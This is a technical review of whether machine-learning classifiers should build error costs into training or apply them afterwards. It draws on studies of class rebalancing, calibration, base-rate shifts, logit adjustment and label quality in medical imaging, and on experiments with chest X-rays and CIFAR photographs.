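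The team first used records of 3,369 premenopausal women who had surgery for an ovarian or nearby tumour. About 20% of the tumours were malignant. The team trained logistic regression models on 2,695 of the women to predict malignancy from the woman's age, the size of the tumour and the number of small growths inside it, then tested the models on the other 674.

They measured discrimination by the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher output to a random patient with cancer than to a random patient without it. The AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.80 both with and without rebalancing. They measured calibration by how far the outputs would have to move, in log odds, to be right on average. The required shift was 0.05 or 0.06 without rebalancing, and between −1.32 and −1.50 with it.

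They then ran simulations with 24 combinations of sample size, number of predictors and event rate, using 2,000 simulated training sets for each and a test set of 100,000. The shifts in calibration are almost exactly those that the weighting formula implies. Equalising two classes multiplies the odds by the ratio of their sizes, so the correction should be minus the logarithm of that ratio:

| Data | Share with the event | Correction implied by the formula | Correction van den Goorbergh and colleagues found |
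|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian tumours | 19% | −1.44 | −1.32 to −1.50 |
| Simulation | 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| Simulation | 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| Simulation | 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |

Most of this miscalibration is the distortion that rebalancing produces by design, so it is weak evidence about whether the models learned worse. Adjusting a single constant in each simulated model removed nearly all of the miscalibration.

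The distortion still does harm if nobody corrects it. If a model multiplies the odds of cancer by 4.2, a woman whose true risk is 10% gets an output of about 32%. Doctors who refer everyone above 30% to specialist surgeons will refer her. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues calculated the models' net benefit at each threshold. This is the benefit from the cancers caught minus a penalty for false alarms, which is set by the costs the threshold implies. At thresholds of 0.3 and above, the rebalanced models had a negative net benefit, which is worse than referring no one.

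Discrimination is the better test of learning, because inflating all the outputs leaves the patients in the same order. In the simulations, rebalancing never raised the median AUROC. Undersampling often lowered it, especially when events were rare and there were many predictors. With 2,500 patients and an event rate of 1%, undersampling leaves about 25 patients with the event and 25 without. SMOTE and, to a lesser extent, oversampling also made the outputs too extreme, which changing one constant does not fix.

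With a cut-off of 0.5, the unmodified models caught only about 30% of the cancers, while the rebalanced ones caught between 69% and 75%. Lowering the cut-off of the unmodified models to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, had a similar effect to rebalancing. Maloof (2003) had found the same thing two decades earlier in *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal*. Resampling, moving the threshold and changing the costs produced classifiers on a single curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate.

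Later researchers asked whether the result holds for methods less simple than logistic regression. Carriero and colleagues ran simulations with several machine-learning algorithms. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) reports that in these simulations, models trained without rebalancing were calibrated as well as the rebalanced ones or better. Standard recalibration did not fully remove the overestimated risks, which suggests that for some algorithms the damage is more than a shift in the odds.

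Andersen's team used patient data rather than simulations. They collected ten clinical data sets covering 605,842 people, with outcomes such as death from sepsis, undiagnosed diabetes and low blood sugar in intensive care. The outcomes occurred in 1.85% to 35% of cases. The models included logistic regression, random forests, boosted trees and a neural network. The original developers retrained several of these models themselves, changing only the balance of the training data.

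No method of rebalancing improved discrimination. The typical change in AUROC was −0.002 for oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling and −0.01 for SMOTE, though the change for undersampling was not statistically significant. The Brier score, which is the average squared error of the probabilities, rose by 0.029 to 0.080. For comparison, a model that predicts the base rate of 5% for every patient has a Brier score of 0.048.

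Some evidence supports the other side. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, a paper on deaths after heart surgery, cites work by Welvaars and colleagues in which resampling increased the apparent discrimination of some algorithms but often worsened calibration.

These studies make it hard to recommend routine rebalancing, but they are weaker evidence against Vinciotti and Hand's argument, for three reasons. First, Van den Goorbergh and colleagues simulated outcomes with a logistic formula, so logistic regression could represent the true probabilities, and Vinciotti and Hand already concede that adjustment after training works then. Second, the AUROC measures how well a model ranks all patients, so it could stay the same while the model became better near the threshold and worse elsewhere. Third, the researchers resampled the data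 to equal class sizes instead of putting cost weights in the loss. The two methods are arithmetically equivalent, but Caplin and colleagues point out that they can affect training differently.

### When the probabilities are wrong

Adjusting for costs after training depends on accurate probabilities, particularly near the threshold. Margineantu warned that many algorithms' probability estimates had proved inaccurate. Neural networks are typically overconfident, meaning their probabilities are too close to 0 or 1.

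Training on cross-entropy can make a network overconfident. Suppose a network has nearly memorised its training images, so that every raw score is on the correct side of zero. Multiplying all the scores by 1.5 moves every probability closer to its label and lowers the training loss. The network makes as many mistakes on new images as before, but with more confidence.

At a threshold of 0.01, a stretch of this size changes decisions. A patient with a true risk of 0.02 should have a raw score of −3.9. Multiplying that score by 1.5 gives −5.8, which corresponds to a probability of 0.003. This is below the threshold, so the doctor sends home a patient who should have been flagged.

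Weighted training has an advantage here. With weights of 99 to 1, the same patient should have a raw score of 0.7 and an output of 0.67. Multiplying the score by 1.5 raises it to 1.05 and the output to 0.74, which is still above the cut-off of 0.5. That cut-off corresponds to a raw score of zero, and stretching scores away from zero never moves one across it. The advantage disappears if the errors take another form, such as all the scores shifting in one direction.

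Defenders of adjustment reply that engineers can measure this fault and correct it. In recalibration, they take labelled examples that the network did not train on and fit a simple function from its raw scores to the observed frequencies. Platt scaling, named after John Platt, fits two numbers, a and b, in

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(a·z + b)))

For the stretched network above, a = 0.67 and b = 0 would undo the stretching. Isotonic regression instead fits a rising series of steps, which can correct more complicated errors but needs more data. Zadrozny and Elkan tried this kind of recalibration with costs, and *Cost-sensitive Multi-class Classification* reports that it greatly improved their decisions.

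Overconfidence may also be a smaller problem in recent image classifiers. When Minderer and colleagues compared 180 classifiers in 2021, the most accurate recent designs also kept their calibration better on images that differed from the training data. The X-ray experiments used an older design, a 121-layer convolutional network, so this finding may not apply to them. Caplin and colleagues note that averaging several networks, or penalising large parameters during training, reduces overconfidence in networks of that type.

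Rare diseases limit what recalibration can do. Autor and colleagues used only the 91,324 X-rays with a single label, so their validation set had roughly 27 pneumonia images for checking the probabilities. Even a group of 1,000 images with a true risk of 1% would contain about 10 cases, give or take 3 by chance, so engineers could easily measure the risk as 0.7% or 1.3%, which are on opposite sides of the threshold.

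Margineantu proposed a way to make good decisions with poor probability estimates. He trained many decision trees and used the spread of their scores to judge how likely a case was to fall on either side of the threshold. On some tasks this did better than some of the best methods that rely on the probabilities alone. His method still applies the costs when making decisions, so inaccurate probabilities do not by themselves require costs in the training loss.

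### When the base rate changes

Probabilities that were accurate in one hospital can be wrong in another just because the disease is more or less common there. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published a correction for this in 2002, a year after Elkan gave a two-class version. The correction multiplies the probability of each class by its new base rate divided by its old one, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

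Suppose a local clinic where 1% of patients have pneumonia adopts a model from a specialist hospital where the rate is 10%. If the model outputs 0.05 for a patient, the correction multiplies 0.05 by 0.1 and the remaining 0.95 by 1.1, then rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives a probability of 0.0048. Under the 0.01 threshold, the specialist hospital should flag this patient but the clinic should not.

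This is the same class-weight formula, with the ratio of new to old base rates as the weight, so engineers can adjust for costs and a new population in one step.

Alsulaimawi (2026), in *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks*, expresses the idea through the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common an X-ray like this one is among people with pneumonia than among people without it. The ratio depends on neither the base rate nor the costs. The doctor flags the patient when it exceeds

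(cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (share without pneumonia / share with pneumonia)

With costs of 1 and 99, this threshold is 0.09 at the specialist hospital and 1 at the clinic. The patient above has a likelihood ratio of 0.47. Alsulaimawi's method estimates a changing base rate from the model's own confident predictions, so it needs no new labels. But it also requires the model's probabilities to be calibrated already.

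All these corrections assume that only the frequency of the disease has changed. If the specialist hospital sees mostly severe pneumonia and the clinic mostly mild cases, the X-rays of ill patients will look different in the two places, and no adjustment to the base rate will make the outputs accurate.

### Logit adjustment

Datasets with many classes can be extremely imbalanced. A collection of wildlife photographs may contain thousands of pictures of one species and five of another. In 2021, Menon and colleagues proposed correcting for this by adjusting the logits, which are a network's raw scores. Their method has two forms, which *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (Zhu, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares.

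In the post-hoc form, engineers train on plain cross-entropy and then subtract τ·log π from each class's score, where π is the class's share of the training data and τ sets the strength of the correction. With τ = 1, this is the same as dividing each probability by the class's share and rescaling the results to sum to 1. If 1% of the training cases are pneumonia, a predicted pneumonia probability of 0.05 becomes 0.84, the same output that weights of 99 to 1 produce. To apply costs without balancing the classes, engineers instead add the logarithm of each class's cost weight to its score.

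In the training-time form, engineers add τ·log π to the scores when computing the loss, but not when using the model. With τ = 1, this adds −4.6 to the score of a class with a 1% share. To give a pneumonia image a high probability during training, the network therefore has to produce a score 4.6 higher than it otherwise would, and it still produces the higher score once the addition is removed. This builds the correction into training without multiplying the loss on any example. A network that learned the true probabilities would produce the same adjusted scores under both forms.

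Zhu's team points out that the post-hoc form moves the boundaries between classes but does not change the features the network has learned, and that it works only as well as the network's scores are calibrated. Menon and colleagues had already tried values of τ other than 1 because these could make up for imperfect calibration.

The same comparison includes two extensions from 2025. Cortes and colleagues placed the training-time loss in a broader family and analysed when minimising such losses leads to the right decisions. Alexandridis and colleagues extended the post-hoc form to programs that locate objects in pictures, and also corrected for where each kind of object tends to appear.

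Zhu and colleagues studied the training-time form on several image collections with rare classes, including versions of ImageNet and iNaturalist. The theory behind τ = 1 assumes unlimited data, and on most of these collections a value of τ other than 1 gave higher average recall (the share of each class's images that the network recognises, averaged over the classes).

That result weakens any argument that relies only on what a perfect model would do. One such argument is that costs can wait until after training because Theorem 1 makes the two methods equivalent. With limited data, changing the loss can change what a network learns. Autor and colleagues scored both methods on the weighted loss to test whether cost weights improve what it learns.

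## The case that the labels matter more than the loss

Engineers judge both weighted training and adjustment after training by how well the model reproduces the labels. Some researchers think the larger mistakes happen before training, when people decide what the labels record. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues called the choice of label "perhaps the single most important decision made in the development of a prediction algorithm" in their 2019 paper, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*.

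### Labels extracted from doctors' reports

Software produced the X-ray labels that Autor and colleagues describe as synthetic. Radiologists at a US National Institutes of Health hospital had written reports on the X-rays during ordinary patient care. The developers of the collection, ChestX-ray14, ran a program that searched these reports for words associated with each disease and tried to exclude sentences that ruled the disease out.

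In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), the radiologist Oakden-Rayner looked at 50 random images with each label and decided whether they showed the condition. He applied a permissive rule, which accepted any label the image could plausibly support, and a stricter rule closer to clinical practice. The last column gives the developers' estimate of the labels' accuracy, which they based on a different collection.

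| Label | Confirmed, permissive rule | Confirmed, stricter rule | Developers' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 60% | 50% | 66% |
| Enlarged heart | 70% | 52% | 100% |
| Collapsed lung | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Emphysema | 14% | 10% | none |
| Normal | 76% | 62% | 87% |

With only 50 images per label, chance alone could move the 60% for pneumonia by about 14 points either way.

Oakden-Rayner thinks the program mostly read the reports correctly, and that the problem is using reports as labels. A radiologist does not list everything visible in an image. If the referring doctor already knows about a condition, the report may say only that nothing has changed. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) explains that the software for a newer collection, CheXpert, labels a condition "blank" when the report does not mention it. An engineer who treats blanks as negatives will mislabel patients who have a condition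 the report left out.

Some errors were systematic. Emphysema is a lung disease, but the word also describes air trapped under the skin, and 86% of the images labelled "emphysema" showed trapped air. In 80% of the images labelled as a collapsed lung, the patient already had a chest drain, and often the lung no longer looked collapsed. A network can score well on this label by detecting drains, which doesn't help a doctor find untreated patients. Among the collapsed-lung images without a drain, Oakden-Rayner confirmed only 60% of the labels.

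Rajpurkar's team asked radiologists to label a separate set of test images, independently of the program. Oakden-Rayner reports that against this new standard, the original labels had an F1 score of 0.288 and individual radiologists scored between 0.35 and 0.44.

His own check has limits. He was the only reader, and the public images are less detailed than the ones the hospital used. The radiologists who wrote the reports may have known that a patient had a fever, which makes pneumonia more likely. He also checked only labeled images, so his figures do not show how many cases of pneumonia the program missed.

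Later collections have similar problems. For *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists each reviewed 120 images from CheXpert and 120 from another collection, MIMIC-CXR. Each agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels. In about a fifth of cases, one radiologist accepted a label that the other rejected.

### Disagreement reduced to one answer

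When experts disagree, most data sets still store a single answer, usually the majority's. Suppose ten radiologists look at an X-ray, and six of them see pneumonia. The stored label is 1, the same as for an X-ray on which all ten agree. This is how the cross-entropy depends on the model's output for the disputed image:

| Output p | Loss on the majority label | Average loss over the ten answers |
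|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

If six of ten people give the same answer, training on the majority label pushes the model's output for that answer towards 1. Engineers can instead train on all ten answers by using the vote shares, 0.6 and 0.4, as the target, called a soft label. The loss is then lowest at 0.6. Cross-entropy is strictly proper in both cases, but that only ensures that the best output is the true probability of the label, whatever the label records.

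Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, tested soft labels using 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes such as cat, dog and truck. Online workers gave 511,400 answers, about 51 per image. The team trained eight neural network designs on the vote shares and, separately, on single labels, then tested them on other pictures.

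On other CIFAR-10 images, training on vote shares as soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% and cut cross-entropy from 0.7 to 0.5. The team also built a harder test from less typical examples, such as ibexes for the class "deer". On that test, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4% and cross-entropy fell from 2.9 to 1.8. These networks were much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right.

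Part of an accuracy gain like this may come from correcting old mistakes, because the most common answer sometimes changes when people label images again. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separates this effect from the effect of recording disagreement by also training networks on the new majority answers. It finds that soft labels help more with calibration than with accuracy, especially on images that people disagree about.

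*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) derives how majority voting affects calibration. In its basic model, every labeller answers independently, and the probability of a "yes" follows a logistic curve. With enough data, a classifier trained on all the answers learns the right probabilities, but one trained on majority votes roughly learns the probability that the majority says yes, which is more extreme. Its log odds are too large by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of labellers.

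The table shows the effect for two X-rays. On one, each reader has a 0.6 chance of seeing pneumonia, and on the other a 0.05 chance.

| Readers per image | Majority sees pneumonia (0.6 each) | Majority sees pneumonia (0.05 each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.001 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.000006 |

Voting does not move either probability across 0.5, so it changes no decisions when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, but it does change decisions when the threshold is 0.01. If a hospital treats the share of readers who see pneumonia as the patient's risk, it should flag the second patient, whose risk is 0.05. A model trained on the majority vote of three readers would output about 0.007, and the doctor would send the patient home. Adding readers, which people usually do to improve the labels, would lower the output further.

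When Cheng and colleagues assumed that the classifier's curve does not match how labellers answer, they found that majority voting also has an advantage. In that case, extra labellers eventually stop improving a classifier trained on all the answers, but they keep slowly improving one trained on majority votes. When the curve does match, the classifier trained on all the answers improves faster. In their experiments on two real data sets and one partly simulated one, using all the answers gave better calibration and fewer classification errors than using majority votes.

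The meaning of a vote share depends on the question. If six out of ten readers agree on whether a patient has pneumonia, all six can be wrong, and a laboratory test might show it, but no test can settle whether an email is polite. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) cites research in which annotators' ratings of politeness varied with their demographic background, and argues that such disagreement is often legitimate. It recommends training on the full distribution of answers, because where people systematically disagree, the distribution estimates the true probabilities far better than any single vote.

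Engineers can do this without a new loss function. On each pass through the data, they can draw one annotator's answer at random for each example and train on it as an ordinary label. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) shows that the average loss then has the same target as with soft labels. The random draws add noise to the training steps, with more noise where annotators disagree more.

The labels used for scoring need the same care. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) gives an example in which people judging whether one sentence follows from another split 62%, 25% and 13% over three answers. A model that outputs 0.62 for the top answer exactly matches the share of people who chose it. But if the test data contain only majority labels, that answer counts as right every time, and the model scores as underconfident on the usual calibration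 measure.

Collecting many answers per example from people is expensive, so some researchers have asked whether language models could supply the varied answers instead. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes recent studies in which the spread of the models' answers only partly matched the spread of people's.

### The question put to annotators

Annotators may agree with each other and still answer a different question from the one the model will be used to decide. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested this with four invented sets of rules for office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. Each set banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal.

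One group of online workers saw the features but not the rule, and said whether each feature was present. The researchers turned these answers into descriptive labels by recording a violation whenever a worker reported a banned feature. Another group read the rule and said whether the meal, dog, outfit or comment broke it, which gave the normative labels. In each setting, 20 people per group judged each of 2,000 items.

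Since the rules depended only on the features, both methods should have found the same violations, but the descriptive labels contained more. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Another group of workers judged the features after learning what setting they were for, and their labels still differed from those of the workers who judged violations.

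The researchers then trained networks on each set of labels and tested them on the normative labels. Networks trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. The drop in accuracy was about as large as the drop from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or throwing away 50% to 95% of the data. For the forum comments, switching to normative labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while keeping the descriptive labels and using a larger network improved it by 2.1%.

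Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people may weigh errors differently in the two tasks. Getting a dog's size wrong only makes the description inaccurate, but wrongly finding a violation could harm the owner. If this explanation is right, normative labels already reflect a judgment about how harmful each error is, and an engineer who adds a weight against false accusations counts the same harm twice.

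Suppose annotators report a violation only when they are at least 80% sure, which is the right threshold if a false accusation is four times as bad as a missed violation. They will label every item that they are 75% sure is a violation as "no violation". A model trained on these labels learns to output a violation probability near 0 for such items. If the building's owners later decide that both errors are equally bad, no formula applied to the model's outputs can separate these items from the ones that clearly comply.

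That favours collecting facts first and applying costs later, as Elkan recommends for probabilities. But training on descriptive labels and raising the cut-off may not be enough. In the experiments, how much people disagreed about the features did not reliably predict how much they disagreed about the violation.

### Health costs as a stand-in for health

In the study by Obermeyer and colleagues, the labels were accurate but measured the wrong thing. US health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs, who get extra help from nurses and more appointments. One widely used algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year. Sicker people usually cost more, and insurers already have the cost data.

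The researchers obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. At the score where the hospital automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Yet the scores predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' costs were $1,801 a year lower. The researchers point to obstacles to getting care, such as transport and work, to Black patients' distrust of doctors, and to doctors' unequal treatment of them.

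Someone who tested the algorithm only against its label would therefore have found little wrong. Putting more weight on expensive patients would not have helped, because it would only have made the model predict costs more accurately.

To isolate the effect of the label, the team trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, with different labels. They then looked at the 3% of patients to whom each model gave the highest scores:

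| Label used in training | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models were reasonably good at finding both expensive patients and sick ones, but the share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubled from the first model to the last.

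The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the model and training process but changed the label to an index that combined health and costs. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

### Label errors under cost weights

Cost weights multiply the effect of label errors. With weights of 99 to 1, a healthy patient wrongly labelled as having pneumonia counts as much in the loss as 99 healthy patients with correct labels.

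In the training data of Autor and colleagues, 30 of every 10,000 X-rays have a pneumonia label. If 60% of those labels are correct, as in Oakden-Rayner's figure, 12 are wrong. In an unweighted loss, the 12 wrong labels make up 0.12% of the total weight. With weights of 99 to 1, they make up 12 × 99 out of 30 × 99 + 9,970, or about 9%. The weights are supposed to make pneumonia cases count for more in training, but 40% of the extra weight goes to patients who do not have pneumonia.

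Errors in the other direction get too little weight. A real case of pneumonia that the program missed counts once, as a healthy patient, when it should count 99 times.

Adjustment after training is also vulnerable, because of the low threshold. Suppose a fraction r of all labels flips at random. A patient whose true probability of pneumonia is q then has a pneumonia label with probability

r + (1 − 2r)·q

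With r = 0.01, even a patient who certainly does not have pneumonia has a 0.01 chance of a pneumonia label. An unweighted model that learns the labels perfectly outputs at least 0.01 for everybody, so the doctor flags every patient. A perfect weighted model outputs at least 0.5 for everybody, so the doctor again flags every patient. If both errors are equally bad, the flips change no decision, because the formula gives a value above 0.5 exactly when q is above 0.5.

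An engineer who knows the flip rate can correct for it, in this case by raising the threshold from 0.01 to 0.0198. When the rate is unknown, *Cost Sensitive Learning in the Presence of Symmetric Label Noise* (2019) proposes resampling the noisy data using the costs and an adjustable setting. Both corrections assume that labels flip at random, but the program that produced the emphysema labels made the same mistake repeatedly.

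Label errors also do more damage when one class is rare, even without cost weights. *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021) reports an experiment with tissue images and photographs of cats and dogs. The researchers kept the number of training images constant, made one class steadily rarer, and compared networks trained on clean labels with networks trained on noisy ones. The gap between the two groups grew as the class became rarer.

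Wrong labels could harm weighted training more than adjustment when the network memorises individual images, because weighting makes a wrong pneumonia label change the parameters 99 times as strongly. A hospital that wants to weight a rare disease heavily therefore has a good reason to have radiologists check its positive labels first, which would not take long with 30 such labels in 10,000 images.

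### What better labels leave open

People on either side of the argument about costs can accept all of this. Even with perfect labels, a hospital still has to decide how many false alarms it would tolerate to avoid one miss, and where to apply that judgment. If its model is limited, Vinciotti and Hand's argument about where the model should be accurate still applies.

Evidence on soft labels does not settle the question either. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes a large 2025 comparison in which training on the vote shares and treating each annotator's answer as a separate example, two simple ways of preserving annotators' disagreement, did better than more complicated ones. The comparison measured how closely the models' outputs matched the spread of human answers, which tests calibration, not whether the decisions were good.

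Poor labels also cannot fully explain what Autor and colleagues found. They saw the same pattern on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, whose labels do not come from medical reports. When they gave extra weight to the class "maple tree", adjustment after training produced a lower weighted loss than weighted training in all five runs.

The experiments on labels do not show that labels matter more than the loss in general. Peterson, Balagopalan, Obermeyer and their colleagues changed the labels without also varying cost weights, so their results can't be compared directly with the effect of weighting. Obermeyer's study is the strongest evidence for putting labels first, because changing the label removed most of the measured bias while the training process stayed the same. Even there, somebody has to decide how much health and costs should each count in an index that combines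 them.

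## What happened when both methods were scored on the weighted loss

The studies of labels did not vary the cost weights, and the studies of rebalancing measured calibration and ranking rather than the weighted loss. Autor and colleagues used that loss to compare weighted training with unweighted training followed by an adjustment, in which they converted the networks' outputs with the cost formula. Adjustment after training had the lower average loss in all seven settings they tried, although weighted training should have had the advantage because it directly reduces the loss used for scoring.

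### The X-ray and photograph experiments

For the X-rays, the economists adapted the public code for CheXNeXt, which uses a 121-layer DenseNet, a network whose layers pass their outputs to several later layers as well as the next one. They started with parameters learned on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and trained the network for 40 epochs, or passes through the training images.

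The experiment used only the X-rays with a single label, counting "no finding" as a label. That left 91,324 of the 112,120 images, and the network had to choose among all the diseases instead of answering yes or no for pneumonia. Most pneumonia images also have another label, so this reduced their number from about 1,400 to about 270, with roughly 190 of those for training.

In each of four experiments, the researchers gave a different disease 99 times the weight of every other class. The diseases were pneumonia (0.3% of the training images), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart, 1.2%), pneumothorax (a collapsed lung, 2.4%), and infiltration (a hazy area in the lung, 10.5%). A fifth experiment used inverse-frequency weights for all the classes, so pneumonia counted about 35 times as much as infiltration.

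The other two experiments used the photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The network was a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into squares and learns how they relate. It has 86 million parameters and had already been trained on a larger version of ImageNet, so the economists only had to fine-tune it. The network recognised most classes almost perfectly, so weighting those classes could hardly have improved anything. The economists therefore put the 99-to-1 weight on the hardest class in each collection, cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100.

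Large weights can disturb training just by making the loss, and therefore the changes to the parameters, much bigger. To avoid this, the economists scaled the weights so that a model that always predicts the base rates would have the same loss with and without them. In CIFAR-10, such a model gives each class a probability of 0.1, and its cross-entropy is 2.30. Weights of 99 for cats and 1 for everything else would raise this to 24.9. Dividing both weights by 10.8, to 9.17 and 0.093, brings the loss back to 2.30 and keeps the ratio at 99 to 1.

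The economists trained each version five times because random choices in training make every run produce a different network. They scored the X-ray networks on the test images after every epoch and the photograph networks after every 100 training steps. For each run, they report the lowest weighted loss at any of these points.

### The weighted losses

The table gives the average over the five runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

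| Class with extra weight | Weighted training | Adjustment after training | Reduction in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 (0.796–0.812) | 0.749 (0.743–0.755) | 6.96% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 (0.398–0.408) | 0.383 (0.377–0.391) | 4.49% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 (0.360–0.377) | 0.347 (0.343–0.352) | 6.22% |
| Infiltration | 0.214 (0.212–0.215) | 0.211 (0.210–0.213) | 1.40% |
| X-rays, inverse-frequency weights | 0.723 (0.719–0.729) | 0.696 (0.688–0.703) | 3.73% |
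| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 (0.032–0.035) | 0.024 (0.023–0.025) | 27.3% |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 (0.181–0.195) | 0.159 (0.156–0.161) | 15.4% |

In every setting except infiltration, the worst run with adjustment beat the best run with weighted training. If the two methods were equally good and the runs independent, this would happen in a given setting only once in 252 times. For pneumonia, adjustment also had the lower loss at every epoch in every run. Both methods reached their lowest average loss within ten epochs, so too little training does not explain why weighted training did worse.

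The percentages exaggerate the contrast between photographs and X-rays. The cat experiment has the largest percentage reduction because the vision transformer made so few mistakes that its loss was already close to zero. The absolute reduction was 0.009, whereas a model that predicts only the base rates has a loss of 2.30. Because the averages are rounded to 0.033 and 0.024, the actual reduction could be anywhere from about 25% to 30%.

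The five X-ray experiments all have the same starting loss, so their absolute reductions are comparable. The reductions were 0.056 for pneumonia, 0.027 for inverse-frequency weights, 0.023 for collapsed lung, 0.018 for enlarged heart and 0.003 for infiltration. The rarest disease had the largest reduction and the most common had the smallest, but collapsed lung had a larger reduction than enlarged heart despite being more common, and four diseases are too few to establish a pattern.

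Wrong labels don't obviously explain the result either. Oakden-Rayner found the collapsed-lung labels far more reliable than the pneumonia labels, but the percentage reductions for the two diseases were similar.

### Unweighted networks without the adjustment

For pneumonia, Autor and colleagues also scored the unweighted networks' outputs before applying the formula. These outputs did worse on the weighted loss than the outputs of the networks trained with weights. An engineer who compared only these two sets of outputs would conclude that weighted training had helped.

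The unadjusted outputs do badly because they estimate the true probability, and the weighted loss is lowest at a different value. Take a group of patients whose true probability of pneumonia is 0.05, with a weight of 99 on patients who have pneumonia and 1 on those who don't. An unweighted network that has learned this probability outputs 0.05, and its average weighted loss on the group is 14.9. Without further training, the formula changes the output to 0.84, and the loss falls to 2.6.

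Comparing weighted training with the unadjusted network therefore mixes two effects, the change in what the network learned and the change in how that learning shows up in its outputs. Adjustment removes the second. Ho and Wookey's experiment had a related weakness, because they never applied the cut-off implied by their costs to the unweighted networks.

### The effect on decisions

The economists also measured decision utility by giving each network credit for every test image it classified correctly, and 99 times as much credit if the image was in the emphasised class. When they used inverse-frequency weights, the credit followed those weights instead. They took the class with the highest output as each network's answer, after adjusting the outputs of the unweighted networks.

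| Class with extra weight | Weighted training | Adjustment after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.292 | 0.309 | 5.82% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.355 | 0.363 | 2.25% |
| Infiltration | 0.597 | 0.597 | 0 |
| X-rays, inverse-frequency weights | 0.125 | 0.130 | 4.00% |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.10% |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.960 | 0.969 | 0.94% |

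Adjustment was never worse on average than weighted training, but in two settings it made no difference. For enlarged heart, its worst run was slightly lower than weighted training's worst run (0.328 against 0.332), and so was its best run compared with weighted training's best.

The economists had expected smaller gaps here, because a better probability improves a decision only if it changes which class comes first. For enlarged heart, the better probabilities evidently changed few decisions, or worsened about as many as they improved.

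The gains for the photographs depend on very few pictures. The standard CIFAR-100 test set has 10,000 pictures, including 100 of maple trees, and each maple tree has a scaled weight of 50. If the economists used that set, recognising one more maple tree raises decision utility by 0.005, so the average gain of 0.009 equals recognising about two more. By the same calculation, the gain for CIFAR-10 equals recognising about one more cat out of 1,000.

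Decisions improved most for pneumonia. The test set, a fifth of the single-label X-rays, has about 18,300 images, roughly 55 of them labeled pneumonia. Even if the adjusted networks had classified every image correctly, a gain of this size would amount to about 13 pneumonia images. The networks were far from perfect, so the true figure is lower. A hospital would still care about a handful of missed cases in 55, but chance could easily produce part of such a difference.

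### How much the comparison can establish

Autor and colleagues used the test images to pick the best epoch of each run. Engineers normally use the validation images for this, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate how well the network really does. Suppose a network's true decision utility stayed at 0.30 throughout training, and chance moved each epoch's score by about 0.01 in either direction. If these movements were independent, the best of 40 scores would be about 0.32.

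Both methods had this advantage, though it helps more when scores fluctuate more. It is unlikely to explain the pneumonia result on the weighted loss, because adjustment was ahead at every epoch. It is a bigger concern for decision utility, where one pneumonia image counts as much as 99 others. The economists attribute some odd results to this dependence on single images. For example, the epoch with the lowest weighted loss did not always have the best decisions. A hospital has to choose one network from one epoch, so it might not get the best figure in both tables.

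Five runs show how much random choices in training affect the result, but they are less informative about how it would change with other patients. The 55 or so pneumonia images make up nearly a quarter of the total weight in the test set, so a different sample could noticeably raise or lower both methods' losses. Some of that variation would cancel out in the comparison because both methods are tested on the same images. A test on X-rays from another hospital would be more convincing.

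Apart from the inverse-frequency weights, the experiments also cover only one cost ratio, 99 to 1, which is extreme. A bank or hospital that considers one error five times as bad as another can't infer from these results whether training with a weight of 5 would make its model worse, or by how much.

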